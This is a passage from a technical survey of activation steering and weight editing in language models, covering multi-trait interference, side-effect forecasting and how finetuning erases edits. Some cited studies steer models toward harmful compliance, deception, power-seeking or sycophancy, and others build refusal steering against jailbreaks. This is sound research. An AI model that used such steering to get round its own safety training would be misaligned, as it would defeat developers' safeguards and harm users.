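*Depth Memory* tested a different design and found that the write rule mattered even less. This design keeps the ordinary stream and gives each token a separate matrix memory, which every layer reads and writes. In a 400-million-parameter model, removing this memory raised perplexity by 0.78, while replacing its recursive least squares updates raised perplexity by only 0.06 with the delta rule and 0.07 with additive writes. Feeding the layers from the memory alone raised perplexity by 1.88.

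These results show that transformers can learn to work with delta-rule writes and may benefit slightly from them. They leave open whether overwriting is a good way to edit an ordinary model, because the later layers in *Deep Delta Learning* learn from the start to use a stream that earlier layers overwrite. An ordinary model's later layers have already learned to use whatever a coordinate normally contains, including variation that an overwrite removes.

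### The later layers are not linear

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects more generally to the common argument that steering is justified because the residual stream is linear, being a sum of all the layers' outputs. Adding a vector at one layer also changes the outputs of all later layers, and the MLPs and normalisation make those changes nonlinear. The new sum is therefore not the old sum plus the added vector, or plus any simple function of it. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same empty sense, because its activation is a sum in which the latest output has weight one and all earlier outputs have weight zero.

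The derivation of LoReFT still holds, because it concerns a single activation at a single layer, but the objection limits what we can conclude from it. The edit sets the coordinate exactly at that layer, and the next layer may change its value. Suppose the next layer adds to the coordinate the amount by which it exceeds 4. Setting the coordinate to 3 then leaves it at 3, but setting it to 5 produces 6, and setting it to 8 produces 12.

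One could repeat the correction at later layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses control engineering for a related purpose. It treats both steering vectors and projections as proportional control, in which each correction is proportional to the current error, and argues that such corrections leave a persistent error. It therefore adds one term that accumulates past errors and another that reacts to their trend. But a fixed steering vector is not proportional to the error of the activation it changes, so proportional control describes an overwrite better than a push.

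Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the stream additively. If so, this additive use comes from training and the architecture doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to test by experiment whether each method works.

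## Steering two traits at once

LoReFT can set several coordinates in one step because its training keeps the directions at right angles. A developer who wants to control two traits usually has a separately measured direction for each, and the two often overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic. If the two directions overlap, removing sycophancy may also remove warmth.

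The trait directions act as overlapping keys, so the algebra of DeltaNet's overlapping writes also predicts where the activation will end up.

### Two directions with a cosine of 0.87

Ogasawara and colleagues report a cosine of 0.87 between the directions for "coordination" (willingness to cooperate with other AI systems) and "power" (wanting influence or control). Suppose two directions u₁ and u₂ of length one have this cosine, and an activation has a reading of zero along both. We want to change the readings to 1 along u₁ and −1 along u₂.

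Ordinary steering adds u₁ and subtracts u₂, and the order doesn't matter. Each push also moves the other reading by 0.87, so the readings end at only 0.13 and −0.13. If we wanted a reading of 1 along both directions, adding u₁ and u₂ would overshoot to 1.87 on each.

The result of overwriting depends on the order. Setting the first reading to 1 raises the second to 0.87. Setting the second to −1 then subtracts 1.87u₂, which lowers the first reading by 1.63, to −0.63, so it now has the wrong sign. Alternating the two overwrites converges to both targets, but the first reading takes 11 rounds to reach 0.90.

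A joint solution sets both readings at once. With the directions as the columns of U and the targets in a vector t, the smallest shift that meets both targets is

h ← h + U(UᵀU)⁻¹(t − Uᵀh)

This is EMMET's formula for fitting several facts exactly, with the identity matrix as the key covariance. Here it gives coefficients of about 7.7 and −7.7. The two scaled vectors mostly cancel, but the total shift still has a length of 3.9.

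| Edit | First reading | Second reading | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | 1 | −1 | |
| push along both | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| set the first, then the second | −0.63 | −1 | 1.11 |
| set the second, then the first | 1 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| set both jointly | 1 | −1 | 3.92 |

For targets of 1 and −1, the length of the shift is √(2/(1 − c)), where c is the cosine, so it grows without limit as the directions approach each other. Setting both readings to 1 would need a shift of only 1.03. The joint solution therefore needs a large shift when the targets go against the directions' overlap, and this may take the activation outside the range that later layers handle well.

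### Order effects in a real model

To measure interference in Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues fixed the strength of one trait and varied the strength of the other. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the model's preference for answers showing the first trait. This would be zero if a method controlled the two traits independently.

| Method | Power, while coordination varies (cosine 0.87) | Average of ten pairings (cosines 0.62 to 0.87) | Wealth-seeking, while myopia varies (cosine 0.03) |
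|---|---|---|---|
| push along both | 2.17 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| set the measured trait first | 1.49 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| set the measured trait last | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| orthogonalised setting | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The order in which the traits were set mattered, as predicted. Changing coordination hardly affected power when power was set last, but affected it about ten times as much when power was set first. When the two traits' directions were nearly orthogonal, the order made almost no difference.

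The orthogonalised method writes the part of the activation in the plane of the two directions as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and sets the coefficients z₁ and z₂. Changing one coefficient leaves the other unchanged, so the order can't matter. The method differs from the joint solution above because each reading still depends on both coefficients. Changing z₂ by 1 moves the reading along u₁ by 0.87. Setting the coefficients to 1 and −1 therefore gives u₁ − u₂, with readings of 0.13 and −0.13, the same readings as the two pushes give.

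We should therefore expect some interference to remain, and it does. The orthogonalised sensitivity is 0.83, higher than the 0.67 average of the two overwriting orders. Orthogonalising shares the interference equally between the traits but does not remove it.

It also explains little of the improvement over pushing, because every setting method cut the sensitivity by more than half even for wealth-seeking and myopia, which barely overlap. Setting may do better because it moves activations less. Before rescaling, going from strength −1 to 1 moves an activation by one mean difference with setting and by two with pushing.

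Results from other tests are less consistent. When GPT-5-mini scored written answers from 0 to 10, plain setting could move a trait by only about 0.1 points on average, while pushing could move it by 1.9 to 2.8 and orthogonalised setting by 2.2 to 3.3. On Qwen3-8B, orthogonalised setting gave a wider range of control than pushing when the second trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but a narrower one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

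### Warm but not sycophantic

The next table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama 2 preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| more warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| both, orthogonalised addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| both, orthogonalised setting | 51.5 | 43.0 |

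Ordinary addition gave a warmth of 30.0, close to the 31.0 predicted by summing the separate effects. Reducing sycophancy alone lowered warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector alone raised it by 4.5. The orthogonalised version recovered 12 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy.

The published algebra doesn't explain this gain. Adding a fixed amount to the coefficient z₁ is the same as adding that amount of u₁, so orthogonalised addition should equal ordinary addition unless the step sizes differ. Ogasawara and colleagues also describe orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other. That would be a different edit and could explain the gain.

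Even with orthogonalisation, warmth stayed nearly 20 points below its unsteered level. Overlap between the vectors helps explain why reducing sycophancy also reduces warmth, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so it does not explain why raising warmth changed sycophancy by only half a point. Sycophancy may have had little room to rise because it was already near its ceiling. The warmth vector on its own also added only 4.5 points of warmth, too few to make up for a 35-point loss.

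The training data may be part of the problem. Few examples were both warm and unsycophantic, and Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples meant to show one trait also showed the other. The warmest answer was longer than the coldest for 79.5% of prompts, so the warmth vector may partly represent length.

### Removing the shared part

Subtracting from each vector its projection onto the other gives a push that leaves the other trait's reading unchanged, but the push is weaker. When the cosine between the two vectors is 0.87, what remains of each is 0.49 times as long as the original, and moving its own trait's reading by 1 takes a shift of length 2.03 instead of 1.

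Results with real traits fit this trade-off. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the directions for five personality traits to be orthogonal made them less dependent on each other but substantially weakened the steering. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tried to make models yield less to unsupported pressure while still changing their answers when given good evidence. The directions for these two behaviours had a cosine of about 0.6. Before the shared part was removed, 5 of 36 settings improved the response to evidence without increasing unsupported yielding. Removing it raised that number to 10, although in one of the four models the number fell from 2 to 1.

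*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) instead trains the vectors in sequence. Each vector comes from a classifier that distinguishes high from low levels of a trait. For every trait after the first, the training data include activations already shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. Training the classifier to ignore those shifts encourages a direction at right angles to them. Similarly, MEMIT recomputes the keys after changing each layer.

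With this method, Llama-3-8B could show high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together. Vectors trained separately made the text incoherent before the traits had changed much. Hoppe and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, since a vector trained on unsteered activations may not work on steered ones. This mismatch could arise even if the original directions were orthogonal.

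### One rotation for all traits

Directions can also oppose each other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The trait vectors also differed in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest can dominate a plain sum.

Their method, ORBIT, replaces the sum with a single rotation. It first builds a subspace from two directions per trait, the mean difference and the main remaining direction of variation. For each token, it measures the activation along each trait's mean difference and selects the traits with negative values. It adds up their directions, giving more weight to traits with more negative values, and rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along the sum. That part keeps its length, and the rest of the activation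 doesn't change. ORBIT takes all the measurements before rotating, so the order of the traits doesn't matter.

The rotation is a compromise between the two traits because it has no target value for either. Suppose directions u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of −0.45, and a token's readings are −1 along u₁ and −3 along u₂. The weighted sum is u₁ + 3u₂, and its dot product with u₁ is 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, so the reading along u₁ is still negative after the rotation.

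Ghasemi and colleagues tested pairs of traits drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, and a language model scored each trait from 0 to 10. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score was 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with ordinary addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. But ORBIT also scored higher than addition when steering one trait at a time, 3.99 against 2.69, where no second vector can interfere. Adding a second trait increased ORBIT's lead only from 1.30 to 1.53 points. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the lead grew more, from 0.59 to 1.75.

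ORBIT also has an optional push after the rotation, and this push contributes much of the method's effect. In a sweep over all trait pairs on Qwen, the average score was 2.13 at zero steering strength, 2.43 with the rotation alone and 3.51 with both.

Applying separate rotations one after another gave some evidence that order matters. Rotating towards sycophancy and then empathy gave an empathy score of 7.31, while the opposite order left it at 6.75, the same as without steering. Sycophancy stayed near 2 in both cases, so the order can't explain why it failed to move. ORBIT raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44.

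### Vectors that hardly overlap

If overlap causes the interference, orthogonal vectors should combine well by plain addition. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vectors for output language, conciseness and fewer refusals. In four Llama and Qwen models, the language vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other two. The language vectors worked best in an earlier layer, and the other two worked best near the middle.

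Adding the language and refusal-related vectors at these layers worked well and, on average, did better than prompting in all four models. Combining language and conciseness was less reliable and generally did worse than prompting. Kang and colleagues point to a slight overlap between language and conciseness in late layers, but call the evidence linking orthogonality to how well traits combine preliminary.

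One reason for that caution is that they added the vectors in early and middle layers, where the overlap was close to zero for both pairs. Another is that the comparison with prompting favours the refusal-related pair, because models often refuse such prompts but readily follow a request to be brief. Even so, the results show that plain addition can work when the directions barely overlap and each vector has a suitable layer and strength.

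### Traits the model already shows

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, using the same layer and the same high strength throughout. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other dropped by more than 20 points out of 100 from its level when steered alone. In the other 40, both traits dropped by more than 20 points.

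All 40 of these failures came from the 120 pairs in which the unsteered model showed neither trait strongly, and none from the 51 pairs in which it already showed at least one. Cosines between vectors don't capture this difference because they don't depend on where the activation starts.

Zeng and colleagues used pushes. Unlike a push, an overwrite depends on the starting point, so it would barely change a trait that is already present. Repeating their tests on the 171 pairs with joint overwrites would show how many of the 40 failures come from adding too much and how many remain when both readings are on target.

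## Changes nobody asked for: side effects of steering

Steering one trait can change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that becomes more concise but also seems less expert.

The regression view treats the activation h as a memory that later layers read through fixed directions, so that a direction f returns the number f·h. Steering by a vector δ changes this reading by f·δ. A change of 2 should do little harm to a reading that normally ranges over hundreds, and much more to one that normally stays between 0 and 1. Harm from steering should therefore grow with the size of the shift relative to ordinary activations.

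Side effects should also be mutual. Suppose each behaviour i has a unit vector uᵢ that is used both to steer it and to measure it. Adding u₁ then changes the measurement of the second behaviour by u₁·u₂, and adding u₂ changes the measurement of the first by the same amount.

### The least disruptive edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, designed a method called COAST to keep unwanted changes small. If steering turns h into x, the reading along f changes by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all the directions f that matter gives

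(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ

They call this quantity collateral damage. COAST rescales h and the target direction d to length one. It then minimises the damage over all vectors x of length one whose cosine with d equals a chosen value α.

Without the constraint on length, the solution would have a familiar form. To change the reading along d by an amount a, the least damaging shift is

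δ = aΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

This is the formula that ROME uses to spare ordinary keys, with d in place of the key and Σ in place of C. With the constraint on length there is no general formula, so COAST takes small downhill steps among the activations that satisfy both constraints. It starts from the solution for the case where Σ is the identity matrix. The damage is then just the squared distance ‖x − h‖², and the nearest permitted point lies in the plane of h and d:

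x = αd + √(1 − α²) u

where u is the part of h at right angles to d, rescaled to length one. This rotation towards d is a steering method in its own right, called Slerp.

Nobody has a list of the directions that later layers read, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text as Σ. ROME's C is the same kind of average, but in ROME the activations are the keys, so C shows which weight changes would affect the layer's output on ordinary text. COAST treats the activation as the memory, and the keys are the directions that later layers read from it. The average of hhᵀ describes what the stream usually contains, which may differ from what those layers read.

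This choice of Σ also conflicts with measuring a shift against the usual range of activations. Suppose ordinary activations have a mean square of 9 along one coordinate and 1 along another. A shift of 3 is then no larger than a typical value on the first coordinate, but three times a typical value on the second. If harm comes from leaving the region that later layers handle well, as Xu and colleagues assumed to explain their preference and utility curves, the shift along the second coordinate should do more harm. But COAST assigns a damage of 81 to the shift along the first coordinate and 9 to the shift along the second.

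Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, and measured the steered models' accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary addition. The choice of Σ contributed little to this gain. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points below Slerp's to 2.1 above it, and its accuracy was within 0.3 points of Slerp's. Most of the advantage over addition must therefore come from fixing the length and the final cosine, which Slerp also does.

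They also found that accuracy fell as collateral damage rose in Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the data came from running two methods at a range of strengths, so almost any measure that grows with strength would have correlated with the loss. The result supports the idea that larger shifts do more harm, but not this way of measuring them.

### Leaving harmless inputs alone

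A refusal vector makes a model turn down jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. Added everywhere, it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the constant vector r with a linear function of the activation:

h ← h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should return almost nothing for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones.

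They collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H and require ΔH = 0, so each row of Δ must be orthogonal to every harmless activation. As in AlphaEdit, they use HHᵀ to build a matrix P that projects onto directions along which these activations are close to zero. The protection is only approximate because the activations may not be exactly zero along those directions.

For harmful prompts, let the columns of Z be their activations after projection by P, and let every column of R be the refusal vector. AlphaSteer minimises

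‖ΔZ − R‖² + γ‖Δ‖²

where γ sets the penalty on large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(ZZᵀ + γI) = RZᵀ, so

Δ = RZᵀ(ZZᵀ + γI)⁻¹

This is ridge regression. With a single harmful activation k it becomes

Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (γ + kᵀPk)

which is AlphaEdit's write for one fact when γ = 1. The prediction error is r itself because the new matrix starts at zero and returns nothing. AlphaSteer therefore adds a real linear memory next to the residual stream, with activations as keys and the refusal vector as the value. Both exist before the fit. The matrix HHᵀ also plays the same role as C in ROME, since it records which keys ordinary inputs use. ROME makes changes along heavily used directions expensive, while AlphaSteer forbids them.

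For example, suppose harmless activations use only the first of two coordinates, and we fit Δ to the harmful activation (3, 4) with a tiny γ. The edit then adds the refusal vector r multiplied by a quarter of the second coordinate. It adds nothing to (5, 0), r to (3, 4) and r/2 to (3, 2). Because the memory is linear, the edit has no threshold below which it turns off, so it adds −r to (3, −4) and pushes that activation away from refusal.

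This mattered little in practice. Sheng and colleagues ran seven kinds of jailbreak on three models and averaged the scores from four benchmarks, which covered general instructions, mathematics and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Steering | Attacks resisted (%) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| | refusal vector everywhere | 100.0 | 29.1 |
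| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 20.6 | 77.6 |
| | refusal vector everywhere | 100.0 | 19.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 24.7 | 63.8 |
| | refusal vector everywhere | 99.4 | 2.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection with almost no side effects. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher, while the constant vector stopped all of them. These prompts may produce keys too different from the fitted ones to retrieve the whole refusal vector.

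These gains are far larger than COAST's over Slerp, probably because the two methods use their matrices for different purposes. COAST is designed to move every activation more gently, whereas AlphaSteer hardly moves most of them. But AlphaSteer depends on harmful prompts having components that harmless ones rarely have. A trait such as warmth should appear in ordinary conversation, so steering toward it can't rely on this difference.

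### Sixty-seven behaviours, measured against each other

Ong and colleagues tested how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from giving examples to detecting harmful intent, and made a difference-in-means vector for each. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They applied each of these at five strengths, all mild enough to keep the text intact, on 96 prompts from six kinds of task. Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting tables of cross-effects is the slope of one behaviour's score against the strength of one vector. Each table required about 128,000 answers.

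Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

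The cosine between two steering vectors only weakly predicted how strongly one behaviour affects the other, which is evidence against overlap between directions as the cause of these effects. For behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in the three models. The best of five similarity measures explained at most 23%. The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction, a common safety check, also did not reliably predict the effect on refusal.

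Many effects also weren't mutual. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, and stricter tests of each pair confirmed nearly all of these cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Differences in vector strength and score sensitivity could explain effects of unequal size, but not opposite signs.

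Two other studies had similar results. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours in four models and measured 1,176 cross-effects at equal relative strength. The cosine correlated at 0.29 with the signed effect but only 0.04 with its size. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took one behaviour's vector and subtracted its projection onto another's. Steering with the remainder could still produce the other behaviour, at rates of up to 80%.

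### Linear, but with separate directions for writing and reading

These results rule out an account based only on overlap between steering vectors, but they don't rule out a linear one. The prediction of mutual effects was based on the assumption that the same direction both produces a behaviour and reveals it. If each behaviour instead has a steering vector v and a separate reading direction r, steering behaviour A changes the reading for B by r_B·v_A and steering B changes the reading for A by r_A·v_B, and these two numbers need not be equal.

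For example, let v_A = r_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8) and r_B = (−0.5, 1). Each steering vector raises its own behaviour, A by 1 and B by 0.5. Steering B also raises A by 0.6, but steering A lowers B by 0.5, even though every step is linear and the cosine between the steering vectors is 0.6. Removing the overlap between the steering vectors wouldn't remove A's side effect on B, because that effect depends on the overlap between v_A and r_B.

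*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for small shifts. When steering adds αd to the activation, a later feature changes by about α times the dot product of d and the feature's gradient. The gradient, which is the direction in which the feature rises fastest, acts as a reading direction.

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects using only ordinary, unsteered text. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe r to predict its score from activations four or five layers after the steered one. They then used ridge regression to fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steered layer. The forecast effect of vector v on the behaviour is r·Wv. The table uses rank correlations to show how well several methods ranked the side effects of vectors whose measured effects the methods had not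 used.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine of the two steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| the same, after rescaling by C^(−1/2) | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| probe applied to the steering vector | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| probe applied to Wv | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| probe applied to the measured shift | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| highest possible, given measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

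Replacing one steering vector with a probe helped in both Gemma models, and carrying the shift forward through W helped in all three models. Among the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine got 66% to 75% right among its own strongest forecasts, and the differences between it and the method were too small to tell from chance. The probes have the practical advantage of covering behaviours that have no working steering vector.

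The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. Some behaviours change easily no matter what is being steered, so ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecasts did. However, that ranking requires running many steering experiments first.

### Would a better metric close the gap?

The rescaled cosine in the table tests one possible metric, measuring overlap as v₁ᵀC⁻¹v₂, where C is computed from ordinary activations. ROME does the same for keys. This raised the share of variation explained to between 20% and 23% in the Gemma models but lowered it slightly in Qwen. Since v₁ᵀC⁻¹v₂ equals v₂ᵀC⁻¹v₁, no metric of this kind can account for cases where two vectors affect each other's target behaviors in opposite directions.

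A metric could still help in choosing a steering direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive one from the model's output. They measure disturbance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, applied to the predictions for the next token. For a small shift δ it is approximately

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

J is the Jacobian of the later layers, meaning the matrix of first derivatives that best approximates them near the current activation. H is the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score each token, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. G is therefore an average of ffᵀ over directions through which the output reads the activation, the quantity that COAST needed and had to approximate. If q is the direction that raises a concept's score fastest, the least disturbing way to raise the score by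 ρ is

δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

which has ROME's form again.

For the same change in the concept, replacing the metric G with the identity matrix typically multiplied the disturbance to unrelated tokens by 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The concepts were verb endings, such as "run" becoming "runs", so we don't know whether the benefit extends to warmth or honesty over a whole answer. Because G depends on the current activation, a single stored steering vector no longer suffices. The method has to compute a new direction for each activation, which took a few hundred partial runs per case in the larger models.

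### Or do the nonlinear layers explain it?

The same cross-effect data give reason to doubt that nonlinearity is the main problem. Scores rose or fell almost linearly as steering strength increased, and adding a quadratic term typically explained only another 6% to 8% of the variation. This shows that the shifts were mostly small enough to avoid strong curvature, but it doesn't prove that a single linear map works for every vector and every text.

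Ong and colleagues then replaced Wv with the shift they measured in the steered model, which includes every nonlinear effect between the two layers. As the table shows, this improved the forecasts only in Gemma-3-12B. The probes were a larger source of error. When the team fitted new reading directions to the measured effects of steering and tested them on vectors left out of the fit, the rank correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. These directions can't be used to forecast side effects before any steering, but they are still linear, so a linear readout can account for much more of the side effects than either the cosine or the original probes suggested.

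The probes probably failed because a direction that detects a behaviour in ordinary text doesn't necessarily cause that behaviour when activations are shifted along it. Difference-in-means has the same weakness on AXBENCH, where it detects concepts well but produces them badly. Nonlinear layers and the small number of vectors available for fitting may explain some of the remaining gap. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of single layers across different texts. The Jacobians' dominant directions agreed fairly well in early and late layers, with a similarity of about 0.8, but less well in the middle layers, where developers usually steer.

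### What steering costs in ability

Side effects on general ability are easier to measure than those on personality, and developers can set a limit on them. Raj set such limits for difference-in-means vectors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, he chose the strength that had the largest effect among those that seemed to lower scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. He then repeated the tests at that strength on new questions.

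The average effect on behaviour was almost the same in both rounds, at 0.125 in the first and 0.124 in the second. The settings were less consistent at staying within the limits on lost ability. With a limit of 1 point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both tests again. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj notes that the strictest limit is hard to confirm with the number of questions used, so some settings may have failed without doing real harm.

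Protecting three benchmarks did not prevent losses elsewhere. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by about 10 points on average. Each setting was tested on only 64 of these problems, so just 14 of the 56 drops were clear on their own. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and the increase in prediction loss correlated at 0.82 with the added vector's length relative to a typical activation. This is good evidence that harm grows with the vector's relative size, even when size is measured by ordinary length.

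Side effects depend on a steering vector's sign as well as its length. In their comparison of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with strength, but some weak vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score. With their signs reversed, the same vectors gave no benefit or did harm. A damage measure such as δᵀΣδ can't explain this difference, because it has the same value for δ and −δ.

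In that comparison, every activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had more side effects. One of them, Heyman and Vandeputte's method of editing all layers, raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. Yang and colleagues averaged side effects over eleven measures.

The result depends little on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The main tests used English prompts, and side effects tended to be larger in other languages. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods, including prompting, made answers less relevant to the instruction than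 they did in English.

Prompting isn't the best method for every goal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also found prompting strongest on AXBENCH, but its own steering method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it used. *One Token Can Be Enough* tested ordinary addition and COAST on four models and five tasks. It found that steering only a few tokens, or even one, often preserved more general ability than steering for longer, for a similar change in behaviour, and that the trade-off was competitive with prompting.

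## What later finetuning does to an edit

A weight edit lasts until later updates, from either more edits or ordinary training, write at overlapping keys. An activation edit lasts only while someone applies it, but it can leave traces in the text already generated and in the attention cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

### The overlap formula

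Suppose an edit has made a matrix W return v for the key k. Finetuning then takes one gradient step on a different pair, with key q and prediction error e. The step adds ηeqᵀ to W, so the readout for k becomes

v + η(qᵀk)e

Finetuning on a new example weakens the old association in proportion to the overlap between the example's key and the edit's key k, and to the model's prediction error on the example, just as DeltaNet's second write partly undid its first. The example leaves the edit unchanged if its key is orthogonal to k or if the model already gets it right.

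The formula also holds for one plain gradient step of finetuning if e is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, even though finetuning doesn't minimise squared error at W. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar product for a whole network trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. That result is a first-order approximation, meant for small steps and short runs.

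Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, cover a complete finetuning run. They predict the change in the model's outputs on old inputs as

K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ e_B

where e_B contains the prediction errors on the new task before training, K_AB the overlaps between old and new inputs, and K_BB the overlaps among new inputs. The number λ penalises distance from the old weights. For a single new pair and a linear memory, this reduces to e(qᵀk)/(‖q‖² + λ). The prediction is exact when training changes only a linear output layer, and approximate when it changes the whole network.

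The experiments used image classifiers. On a series of five digit-recognition tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 99.6 points without protection and by 99.5 points with a penalty on changes to important weights. With a penalty on changes to the most exposed outputs, it fell by only 11.3 points. In RLSEdit, the penalty on weight changes also mattered much less than the protection of readouts.

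The formula for one matrix leaves out the other layers. Finetuning earlier layers can change the key that a prompt produces, and finetuning later layers can change how the model uses v.

### Success rates before and after

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and then finetuned them on commonsense questions. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to produce weight changes. They finetuned either all the weights or only a small addition to them (LoRA or its variant DoRA). The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

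| Model | Editor | Before finetuning | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits on GPT-J survived, but LoRA finetuning removed a large share of the edits on the other two models wherever editing had initially worked well. Llama 3.1, the newest model in the study, behaved much like Llama 2. The success rate of its MEND edits fell from 82.2% to 63.4% after DoRA finetuning.

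Finetuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, generally damaged edits more than finetuning on the commonsense questions. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, edit success was 75.6% after DoRA finetuning on HotpotQA and 89.9% after DoRA finetuning on the commonsense questions. The overlap formula may explain this, because HotpotQA contains many named people and places, whose keys should resemble those of edited subjects.

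Some of the published numbers look wrong. The table's four MEMIT results for Llama 2 are identical to the ones reported for CounterFact. A separate count of edits that stopped working gives zero for a case in which success fell by 66 points.

### Does AlphaEdit leave its edits exposed?

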